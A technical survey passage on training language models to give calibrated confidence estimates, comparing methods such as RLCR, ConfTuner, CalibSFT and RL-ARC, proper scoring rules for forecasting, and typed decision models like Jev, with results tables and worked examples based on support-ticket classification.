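### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

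For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so that some questions were answerable and others were mostly guesswork. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets on mathematics, science, trivia and common sense. In one comparison method, they trained the model for correctness only and then trained a second model of the same size to judge its answers.

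| Method | Accuracy (HotpotQA) | AUROC (HotpotQA) | ECE (HotpotQA) | Accuracy (other sets) | AUROC (other sets) | ECE (other sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

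RLCR lost about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA and nearly eliminated the calibration error. Its Brier score of 0.21 was only modestly better than the 0.235 that a constant forecast of 62% would have scored. On the other datasets, RLCR's ECE was less than half that of the model trained for correctness, but an average gap of 0.21 is still too large for most uses of a probability.

Results on a single unfamiliar dataset can also mislead. The model trained for correctness gave a confidence of 85–100% on almost everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time.

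Most of the improvement came from the reward. Making the model trained for correctness discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when it skipped the discussion, but it used fewer than half as many tokens. These results suggest placing "confidence" after the verdict in a schema, with a short field for doubts in between if the company can accept the extra tokens.

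The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 after training for correctness only and 0.23 after training with RLCR.

Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematical problems. ECE on mathematics was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR. A variant that was first trained on 500 written analyses of possible errors was the best calibrated on other subjects, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. This variant often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a habit picked up from mathematics rather than from calibration.

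### The same reward from risk thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, start from the question of when a model should refuse to answer. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold t. The model can then be given a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.8, the reward for a wrong answer is −4, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the model's chance of being right is above 80%.

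They first put a random threshold in each training prompt, but this failed. The model refused at about the same rate whatever the threshold was, and it refused too much even when mistakes carried no penalty.

In their second method, the model always answers and states a confidence q, and the software withholds the answer if q is below t. They rescale the payments to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for a refusal, which leaves the best decision unchanged. The model doesn't know t, so its reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

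```
right answer:  q + (q − q²)  =  2q − q²  =  1 − (1 − q)²
wrong answer: −q + (q − q²)  =  −q²
```

This is exactly the RLCR reward. A model that does well on it therefore serves cautious and adventurous users equally well, since each can apply their own threshold to the same stated probability. If thresholds near 0 and 1 get more weight, the same averaging produces a clipped log score with just enough reward for correctness that the model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose.

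Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. The model trained for correctness alone got 36.1% right, with a smooth ECE of 0.560 and an AUROC of 0.786. The model trained with the Brier version of the reward got 39.5% right, with a smooth ECE of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.902. GPT-5, a much larger model, got 68.0% right but had an AUROC of only 0.706.

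The results on unfamiliar questions only partly support the paper's description of calibration as a transferable "meta-skill". On SimpleQA, training raised the model's AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704, so it had learned something general about which answers were likely to be wrong. But its probabilities were far too high. It was right only 5.8% of the time, and its smooth ECE was 0.459. Its Brier score was 0.341, while a constant forecast of 6% would have scored 0.055.

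Wu and colleagues also trained a confidence for each step of a solution, although they had labels only for the final answer. Similarly, a company may need a confidence for every field in a record but know only whether the whole record was right. They combined the step confidences into one number, using either the product or the minimum, and applied the Brier reward to it. With the product, the combined number can be reasonable even when every step is overconfident. Ten steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.11, which is a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution. With the minimum, at least one step has to be near 0.11 to give that result, which pushes the model to identify the weak step. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the minimum gave an AUROC of 0.788 and the product 0.741, compared with 0.617 for the untrained model.

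### Scoring every confidence value at once

Reinforcement learning scores only the number that the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the model's whole distribution over the possible numbers. After the model has answered, they take the probabilities of the 101 tokens from 0 to 100 and rescale them to sum to 1. If P(i) is the probability of writing i%, the loss is

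```
loss = sum over i from 0 to 100 of P(i) × (z − i/100)²
```

Suppose the model writes 90% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586 if its answer is wrong and 0.106 if its answer is right. Training changes the token probabilities directly to reduce this loss. This training needs one checked answer per question and no estimate of the true probability.

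The average loss is lowest when all the probability is on the percentage closest to p. An ideally trained model would write the same number every time, so the spread of probability across its digits would add no information. The loss scores only the confidence token, so it does not directly train the model to answer wrongly.

Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA examples, which took four minutes on four graphics processors. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen. Averaged over HotpotQA and four datasets not used in this training, ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen.

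The method can also help a company that can't train the model it rents. Li and colleagues trained Llama to state its confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Llama's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own, but AUROC rose only from 0.595 to 0.628.

### Confidence values that training rarely reaches

Reasoning models tend to state the same few high confidence values, and Wang and colleagues found that RLCR does not fully correct this. When they trained Qwen3-8B with it, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The model shifted probability among the values it used most until its average confidence was about right, without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

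The mathematics explains why. If the model writes confidence value i with probability P(i), the gradient that raises or lowers that value's logit is

```
P(i) × (average reward for writing i − average reward overall)
```

Suppose an answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.5 in the other 1%. The gradient for the better value, 0.5, is 0.002, compared with 0.051 if the model wrote each value half the time. When the model writes 0.5 only 1% of the time, eight samples per question would include it on only 8% of questions. ConfTuner avoids this sampling problem, but its loss has the same small gradient, which may be one reason Qwen improved so little.

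As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 and the wrong ones get (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, so the targets average 0.6, the same as the success rate.

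Most questions were too easy or too hard to be informative, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore draw an equal number of examples for each target value. They train the model to write the target confidence for every response, but to imitate the reasoning and answers only from correct responses.

The table shows averages over eight mathematical test sets and eight sets on other subjects.

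| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (maths) | AUROC (maths) | ECE (maths) | Accuracy (other) | AUROC (other) | ECE (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

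Combining CalibSFT with RLCR beats RLCR alone in every column. CalibSFT is not enough by itself, possibly because of its targets. A model that is right 60% of the time but can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones learns to write 0.8 on 60% of its runs and 0.3 on the others, when it should write 0.6 every time. RLCR's Brier reward then favours 0.6, which the model can now reach.

CalibSFT also reduced ECE for four other training methods. One of them, DCPO, trains the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately because, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains, the gradients for accuracy and calibration can conflict. CalibSFT reduced DCPO's ECE on other subjects from 0.324 to 0.173. ECE also depended on which confidence values the model could write. With CalibSFT and RLCR, ECE on mathematics was 0.086 when the model could write any multiple of 0.01, 0.121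 when it could write only multiples of 0.05, and 0.159 when it had to choose between "low", "medium" and "high".

### Confidence in the reasoning, and the cost in accuracy

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers, a confidence a in its answer and a confidence r in its reasoning. They start with the RLCR reward for a and subtract a further penalty, with weights u and v:

```
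right answer:  u × (a − r)²
wrong answer:  v × r²
```

The penalty discourages a gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee trained three models on math problems and tested them on six math test sets and six others.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy (maths) | ECE (maths) | Accuracy (other) | ECE (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
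| Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correctness | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (DeepSeek-R1) | Correctness | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

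On mathematics, RLCR lost little accuracy for the two Qwen models but 7.4 points for Llama. The theorem that calibration need not reduce accuracy describes the best possible policy, and a limited training run can fall short of that policy. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR was more accurate than the correctness reward for two of the three models.

RL-ARC recovered much of the lost accuracy and had the lowest ECE throughout, but its reward is no longer proper. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 0.63. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so some of the improvement there may come from lowering stated probabilities in general. Lee and Lee's comparison of the two penalties fits this explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B on other subjects, the penalty after wrong answers reduced ECE from 0.20 to 0.15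 by itself, while the penalty after right answers gave an ECE of 0.21.

### Several answers, each with a confidence

One answer with one confidence doesn't tell the support company how likely a security breach is when the model's top answer is "billing". Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR to a list. The model writes K different answers with a confidence for each, and earns

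```
reward = number of right answers − average over the K answers of (q − z)²
```

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and short programming tasks. They compared its answers with three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

On the diagnostic questions, where several conditions can count as right, the trained lists contained 0.77 right answers on average, against 0.65 for the separate samples, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. The first answer on the list was right less often than the single answer, 43% of the time against 55%. Both were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 for the list's first answer and 0.02 for the single answer. On the programming tasks the list did better, and even its first answer was right more often, 48% of the time against 27%, but both models were badly overconfident.

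On HotpotQA, the model was overconfident in a way that matters for any schema with a list of options. Each question had one right answer, and only 27% of the lists contained it, so the three confidences should have added up to about 0.27 on average. They tended to add up to 1 instead. The first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues had allowed totals below 1, but the model rarely produced them during training. A company that trains a model to produce such lists could add a "none of these" option, to which the model could assign the remaining probability.

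### Training on events that have since happened

When a model forecasts an event, it outputs only a probability. It can't raise its reward by choosing an easier answer or a deliberately wrong one, so the reward needs no correctness term and the log score is safe to use.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five proper scores as rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They built yes-or-no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a candidate would win an election. For each question, the open model GPT-OSS-120B received only information from before a cutoff date, reasoned, and stated a probability. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model with each score on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others.

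| Reward | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards are highest on average for an honest forecast, but they train the model differently because they weight errors differently. Beta(8,8) did worst, perhaps because it gives little weight to errors at low probabilities and only 28.5% of the test events happened. The differences between the other four are small, and most of the comparison uses only one training run per reward.

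Always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Relative to that baseline, the original model had a skill score of 0.09, and training with the Brier reward raised it to 0.19. Much of the gain came from better calibration, since the ranking improved only slightly.

Turtel and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found to cause overconfidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the size of the distortion for any number of outcomes. GRPO in effect divides each outcome's probability by the spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs, and then rescales.

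Suppose an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and the model's forecasts are close to 0.8. A small change in the forecast then changes the Brier penalty four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing the rewards by their spread within the group removes this difference. The odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so the algorithm moves the forecast towards 0.94 instead of 0.8. Subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the spread avoids the problem, and Damani and colleagues also did this.

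Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search for evidence as well as to forecast. During training, the model forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates before the outcome. On later events with several possible outcomes, training reduced the Brier score, summed over all the outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. Assigning equal probabilities to every outcome would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the original model.

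### What the training data must provide

These rewards require only a record of whether each answer was right, not the true probability. Over many similar cases, the average reward is highest when the stated probability matches how often the answers are right. For the "urgent" field, the company can use the experienced agents' later verdicts. For a forecast that a customer will cancel within a month, it has to wait a month to see whether the customer does. Many companies could collect enough data, since ConfTuner used 2,000 examples and Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions.

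The labels have to be accurate because the model learns the frequencies in them, including the mistakes. Damani and colleagues kept only math problems with numerical answers because errors in automatic checking could make training unstable. For forecasts, the outcome must also be absent from the model's pretraining data. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may appear there. Training on outcomes the model has already memorized would teach it to give very high confidence. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events that took place after the model's release.

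The questions also need to vary in difficulty. If the model were right on 90% of every kind of ticket in the training set, it could get the highest reward by writing 0.9 each time, and would not learn which tickets it is more likely to get wrong. This is why Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs from some questions and Wang and colleagues balanced their targets. A company could include vague and incomplete tickets in its training set as well as clear ones.

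Above all, the training questions should resemble those the model will meet in use. Calibration was often much worse on unfamiliar subjects. RLCR's ECE, for example, rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other datasets. But with RL-ARC, two of Lee and Lee's three models had a slightly lower ECE on other subjects than on mathematics. In Wu and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, the model could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but the probabilities it stated were far too high. A recalibration curve can correct that kind of error, so a company that moves a trained model to a new kind of ticket should label a sample of the new tickets and fit a curve to it.

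## Training the probabilities of the permitted answers

When a schema lists the permitted values of a field, the model assigns each one a probability when it chooses between them. A developer can train these probabilities directly instead of asking the model to write a number in a separate "confidence" field. The training covers every option, so a company can look up the chance of a security breach even when the model's top answer is "billing".

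### When the right option is known

Suppose a ticket's category can be "billing", "outage" or "security breach", and the prompt labels these A, B and C so that each takes one token. The developer puts the logits of the three letters through a softmax and compares the result with the category an experienced agent chose. If the model gives the options 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the right one is "outage", the two standard scores are

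```
log score   = −ln(0.3) = 1.20
Brier score = (0.6 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.86
```

Training changes the model's weights to lower the score. Both scores are strictly proper, so the average score over many similar tickets is lowest when each option's probability equals its share of the labels. The log score depends only on the right option's probability and has no upper limit. The Brier score, which is summed over the options here, never exceeds 2, so a few mislabelled tickets can't dominate the training.

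*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) adds the two scores together. If several options are acceptable, it scores their total probability. If the options form a scale, such as urgency from 1 to 5, it replaces the Brier score with the ranked probability score, which penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the right level.

### When only the chosen option's result is known

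Sometimes nobody records the right option. If the company sends a ticket to the billing team and the team sends it back, the company learns that "billing" was wrong but not which team was right. (With only two options, one result settles both.)

Reinforcement learning can use this kind of feedback. The model samples an option a with its own probability p(a), and c(a) is 1 if that option turns out to be right and 0 if not. Rewarding the model with c(a) alone would push it towards certainty, as with any reward of 1 or 0. The remedy is to subtract the option's probability:

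```
reward = c(a) − p(a)
```

In the example, "outage" would get 0.7, "billing" −0.6 and "security breach" −0.1. An option with a probability of 0.99 gets only 0.01 when it is right and −0.99 when it is wrong.

Antunes and colleagues, who credit the reward to Anthony Maio's small open model eve-rlcd, give a short proof that it trains calibrated probabilities. The basic reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, multiplies the reward by the gradient of ln p(a), which is the change in the weights that raises the option's log probability fastest. Averaged over the options the model might sample, the update is

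```
  sum over a of p(a) × [c(a) − p(a)] × ∇ ln p(a)
= sum over a of [c(a) − p(a)] × ∇ p(a)
= −½ × ∇ ( sum over a of [p(a) − c(a)]² )
```

The second line follows because p(a) × ∇ ln p(a) equals ∇ p(a). The sum in the last line is the Brier score, so the average update is half the score's negative gradient, even though the company learns only one option's result per ticket.

Suppose that `true` is correct for 70% of a certain kind of ticket and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The average gradient on the logit of `true` is 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.036, so its probability falls towards 0.7. With the ordinary reward, the average gradient is (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.9 × 0.1 = +0.036, and it stays positive however high the probability rises.

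The proof treats the p(a) in the reward as a fixed number. If the training software also differentiated through it, the best probability for `true` in this example would be 0.6 instead of 0.7. A calibrated model's average reward is zero, and a badly calibrated model can have a higher average, so the average reward is not a reliable measure of progress.

Learning from sampled options is also slower. Each update depends on a random draw, and if the model gives "security breach" a probability of 0.001, it will sample that option about once in a thousand tickets. During training, the company has to send some tickets to teams that have a low probability of being right according to the model. Antunes and colleagues score known labels directly because this leads to the same optimum without these drawbacks.

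### Answer tokens after written reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared ways of training the final answer token, such as "Safe" or "B". They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions and content moderation, using only 500 examples per task. They tested each model on other questions from the same data sets and on two data sets it had not trained on. The figures below are averages over the three models and both tasks.

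| Training | Accuracy (same data sets) | ECE (same data sets) | Accuracy (new data sets) | ECE (new data sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 0.209 | 83.0% | 0.156 |
| Supervised, answer token only | 81.4% | 0.058 | 85.0% | 0.068 |
| GRPO, reward of 1 or 0 | 84.1% | 0.150 | 87.9% | 0.115 |
| Calibration-aware GRPO | 83.6% | 0.104 | 89.0% | 0.066 |

Supervised training, which here applies the log score to the answer token, reduced ECE by more than half on both the familiar and the new data sets. GRPO gave higher accuracy but reduced ECE by less and left the models very overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's reduction in ECE to the gain in accuracy, since the models still gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1. The comparison is imperfect because only the GRPO models reasoned before answering.

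Much of the overconfidence comes from the reasoning. When Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from the untrained models, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99. A reward can only favour some of the model's responses over others, and almost none of these responses gave the answer token a moderate probability.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer, taken from another question. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1. So the answer token mostly repeats the conclusion of the text before it, as Welch and colleagues also found for questions about images.

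Yaldiz and colleagues' own method, calibration-aware GRPO, therefore uses GRPO to train only the reasoning and trains the answer token with a log loss. The target for that loss gives the model's answer a probability of 1 if it was right, and divides the probability equally among all the options if it was wrong.

This reduces overconfidence but doesn't produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose the model's reasoning on some kind of safe-or-unsafe question is right 70% of the time. The average target for its chosen answer is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.85. Using the correct option as the target every time would lead to a probability of 0.7, but it could teach the model to give answers that contradict its reasoning. To avoid such contradictions, Yaldiz and colleagues never set the chosen answer's target below an equal share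 of the probability.

### Jev and the words "yes" and "no"

Typed decision models return a probability for every option they are given, without generating text. The developer sends the material to judge, called the state, and one or more questions. Each question has a list of options, usually with a description of when each one applies. Unlike an ordinary trained classifier, a typed decision model can take a new list of options with each request.

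TypeSafe AI launched the best-known of these models, Jev, in September 2026. The *Introduction* to its documentation calls Jev the first "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes the three types of question that Jev answers. For a "Choice" question it picks one of the listed options, for a "Score" question it rates the material against a rubric, and for a "Noul" question it gives the probability that a statement is true. Almeida (2026), the company's founder, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the model can't hallucinate. It can't return an option that the developer didn't list, but it can still give a high probability to the wrong one.

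Almeida calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". According to Antunes and colleagues, TypeSafe had published neither the method nor the model's architecture as of October 2026. The reward with the probability subtracted would fit that name, but outsiders can't tell whether Jev's training uses it.

They can test the finished model, however. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) sent the same questions to Jev, seven open decision models and four general language models. In one experiment they swapped the names of the options in yes-or-no questions while keeping the descriptions fixed. For a support ticket, this would mean attaching the name "no" to the description "needs an answer today" and "yes" to "can wait". A model that followed the descriptions would choose the same description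 after the swap.

On questions about business workflows, the swap changed 50.5% of Jev's answers, whereas resending the same request changed only 1.3%. Its AUROC for these questions fell from 0.89 to 0.31, so the probabilities mostly ranked the cases in the wrong order. On two social-science tasks, the swap changed 97.2% and 84.0% of the answers. For four of the larger open decision models, it changed only 4.2% to 6.5% of the answers to the workflow questions.

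Few companies would name the urgent option "no", so the test exaggerates the everyday risk. But existing systems contain misleading codes and labels, and a name can change the probabilities without reversing the answer. When Rafe and Das named the options with digits or random strings, at most 2.8% of Jev's answers differed from those it gave under the normal names. A company can therefore avoid misleading names by calling its options "o1" and "o2" and putting all the meaning in the descriptions.

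### Making answers independent of order and of other questions

The order of the options and the other questions in the same request can also change a model's answer. Antunes and colleagues at the Brazilian software company Softplan designed an architecture that rules out both effects. Their Narrow Decision Model is a small model that an organisation trains for its own decisions, such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a letter from a court.

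Inside a language model, a mechanism called attention lets the representation of each token draw on those of other tokens. Antunes and colleagues limit which tokens can draw on which. (This attention mask works inside the network and is separate from the schema mask, which removes tokens from the output.) They arrange each request as a tree:

```
ticket text
├── question: Which category is this?
│   ├── option: billing
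│   ├── option: outage
│   └── option: security breach
└── question: How urgent is it?
    ├── level: can wait
    └── level: needs an answer today
```

Each block's representation can depend only on that block and the blocks above it. The ticket text has no blocks above it, so its representation is the same whatever the questions are. A question's representation also depends on the ticket, and an option's also depends on its question and the ticket, but not on other options.

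A network also needs position numbers to track the order of tokens. Ordinarily, moving "outage" from second to third place would change its numbers. Here the numbering of every option starts where its question ends, so the representation of "outage" is the same whether it comes first, last or alone.

A small additional network then compares the options of one question, again without information about their order, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. Reordering the options only reorders the probabilities. Adding or removing another question doesn't change them, because no block of the first question can use information from the other question.

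Antunes and colleagues confirmed this on a trained model. Shuffling the options of 905 questions never changed the top answer, and no probability changed by more than 0.000002, which is rounding error. A small general language model, not trained for the task, changed its answer on 41% of the same questions. Its accuracy was about 28% in both orders, so the problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

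Treating questions as independent loses information when the right answers depend on each other. Separate probabilities for "outage" and "urgent", for instance, don't show whether the two tend to occur together. A developer can write the first answer into the text of a second request, or combine the answers with a fixed rule. For example, Antunes and colleagues calculate a letter's urgency from its type, its deadline and whether it mentions an injunction or a penalty. They multiply the model's probabilities for these answers, which assumes that the answers are independent for a given letter.

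### "None of these"

The probabilities of the listed options sum to 1 even when none of them fits, the same problem as in a schema without a `null` value. A question about a ticket's category therefore needs a "none of these" option. A marker identifies this option in about half of the Narrow Decision Model's training questions that include one. In the rest, the model has to recognise it from its description.

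Antunes and colleagues also train an "adequacy" score for each option, which estimates how well that option fits, independently of the others. The software can therefore abstain when even the best score is low. They tested both approaches, each with a threshold of 0.5, on 627 questions, 146 of which had "none of these" as the right answer.

| Signal for "none of these" | Cases found | False alarms | AUROC |
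|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the explicit option | 25% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| Low adequacy of every other option | 66% | 29% | 0.76 |

The AUROC values are similar, so the main difference is where the threshold falls. A company that wants to catch more of these tickets could lower the threshold for the explicit option.

The probability of "none of these" also depends on how often that answer was correct in the training data. Antunes and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the answer's odds. Suppose 20% of the training tickets fit no category but only 5% of the company's real tickets do. The correction multiplies the odds by (0.05/0.95) / (0.20/0.80), or 0.21, so a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.17. The company must know the real rate, and the correction assumes that the real tickets otherwise resemble the training tickets.

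An explicit option for requests that fit no category also helped Jev. Rafe and Das gave it requests that belonged to none of 150 listed categories. With a confidence threshold chosen to keep errors on ordinary requests near 5%, Jev assigned 31.0% of the unlisted requests to a category. Adding the option reduced this to 19.5%, while the share of ordinary requests Jev handled stayed at about 92%. But four of the open decision models chose the option for at most 16.5% of the unlisted requests, so a company has to test whether its model uses it.

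### Doing without written reasoning

A decision model can't work through a problem in text before it answers. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested Jev on chains of statements in which each person says that another is lying or telling the truth. Jev was always right on one-step chains, but only 62.5% of the time on three-step chains, and from six steps on it did no better than chance. A good average can hide this weakness. On the full set of 10,027 questions from 59 sources, Jev was right 78.9% of the time, more often than any model Gan and colleagues trained.

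Their own model, SanSi, does more computation without writing anything, by passing its internal state through the same 24 layers up to eight times. After each pass, or loop, it produces a probability for each option, and the training applies the log and Brier scores to all eight sets of probabilities. A version trained for this task was right 72.6% of the time on chains of 9 to 16 steps, which were longer than any it had trained on. A larger model that made only one pass was right 50.0% of the time, which is chance.

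The extra loops improved accuracy on the full test set more consistently than they improved calibration:

| SanSi's probabilities | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 loop | 58.4% | 0.105 |
| After 3 loops | 70.4% | 0.082 |
| After 8 loops | 72.0% | 0.093 |
| Average over all 8 loops | 71.8% | 0.044 |

Most answers had stopped changing by the fourth loop, but confidence kept rising for both right and wrong answers. Averaging over the loops halved ECE with almost no loss of accuracy, probably because the average is less extreme when the loops disagree. Eight loops take 7.7 times as much processing time as one.

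Some of SanSi's training questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. For these, Gan and colleagues use a target that gives every option the same probability. The loops helped the model detect missing evidence, reducing the share of such questions it answered firmly from 27.1% after one loop to 17.5% after eight. But the equal split is a convention and may not match how often each answer is correct. If 70% of the tickets with a missing key sentence turn out to be urgent, a calibrated model would assign "urgent" a probability of 0.7, whereas this target trains it to assign 0.5. The company also couldn't distinguish that 0.5 from the 0.5 of a ticket whose evidence is complete but evenly balanced. A separate option for "not enough information" would distinguish the two cases.

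Whether written reasoning improves accuracy depends on the questions. Rafe and Das tested the general model Qwen3.6-27B with and without it. On the workflow questions, accuracy was 73.3% when they read the option probabilities directly and 72.1% when the model reasoned first, which cost about ten times as much. On sorting requests into 150 categories, accuracy was 91.2% without reasoning and 92.8% with it. A decision model also can't fill in the ticket schema's "reason" field. The company could have a language model write the reason afterwards, but that text wouldn't show how the decision model reached its verdict.

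### Calibration on other tasks

A proper score rewards calibration on the training examples, so the probabilities may be wrong on other examples. Rafe and Das measured each model's expected calibration error (ECE) before any correction. The two general language models in the table generated no text in this test, so their figures come from the probabilities of the option labels. Kev-9B is an open decision model. The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, fitted on labelled examples from each social-science task.

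| Model | ECE (workflows) | ECE (150 categories) | ECE (social science) | ECE (social science, rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.251 | 0.038 |
| Kev-9B | 0.087 | 0.377 | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.312 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.244 | 0.058 | 0.409 | 0.071 |

Jev was well calibrated on the first two tasks, but Qwen3.6-27B, which isn't a decision model, was also more or less well calibrated and had about the same accuracy. Every model in the table was poorly calibrated on the social-science questions, which included judging politeness and predicting whether a conversation would turn hostile. Rescaling largely corrected the pooled ECE, although errors in opposite directions on different tasks partly cancel in that figure. Before rescaling, no confidence threshold could select more than a negligible share of Jev's social-science answers while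 keeping the error rate at 5% or less. Rescaling didn't make it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it mostly preserves their ranking by confidence.

Kev-9B's ECE of 0.377 comes from a temperature of 2.3, which its developer had fitted on questions with few options. Without that temperature, its ECE on the 150 categories was 0.051. Suppose the top option has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally. With two options, a temperature of 2.3 lowers the 0.9 to 0.72. With 150 options, it lowers the 0.9 to 0.13, because it raises each of the other 149 probabilities. A company that adds many categories to a schema should therefore refit the temperature.

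The Narrow Decision Model still needed a correction after its developers trained it on proper scores. On invented organisations absent from its training data, its ECE for choices among options was 0.188, and a temperature fitted on similar material reduced this to 0.033. The same temperature made its probabilities worse on public data, raising the log score in one test from 0.123 to 0.232.

What the probabilities measure also depends on where the labels come from. Antunes and colleagues later trained a version on 32,000 real legal documents of 28 types and tested it on 9,092 others. Softplan's existing classifier, itself a language model, labeled both sets. The new model agreed with those labels 91.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.011. The low ECE means that its probabilities match how often the older classifier would agree. They match how often the document type is right only to the extent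 that the older classifier is accurate.

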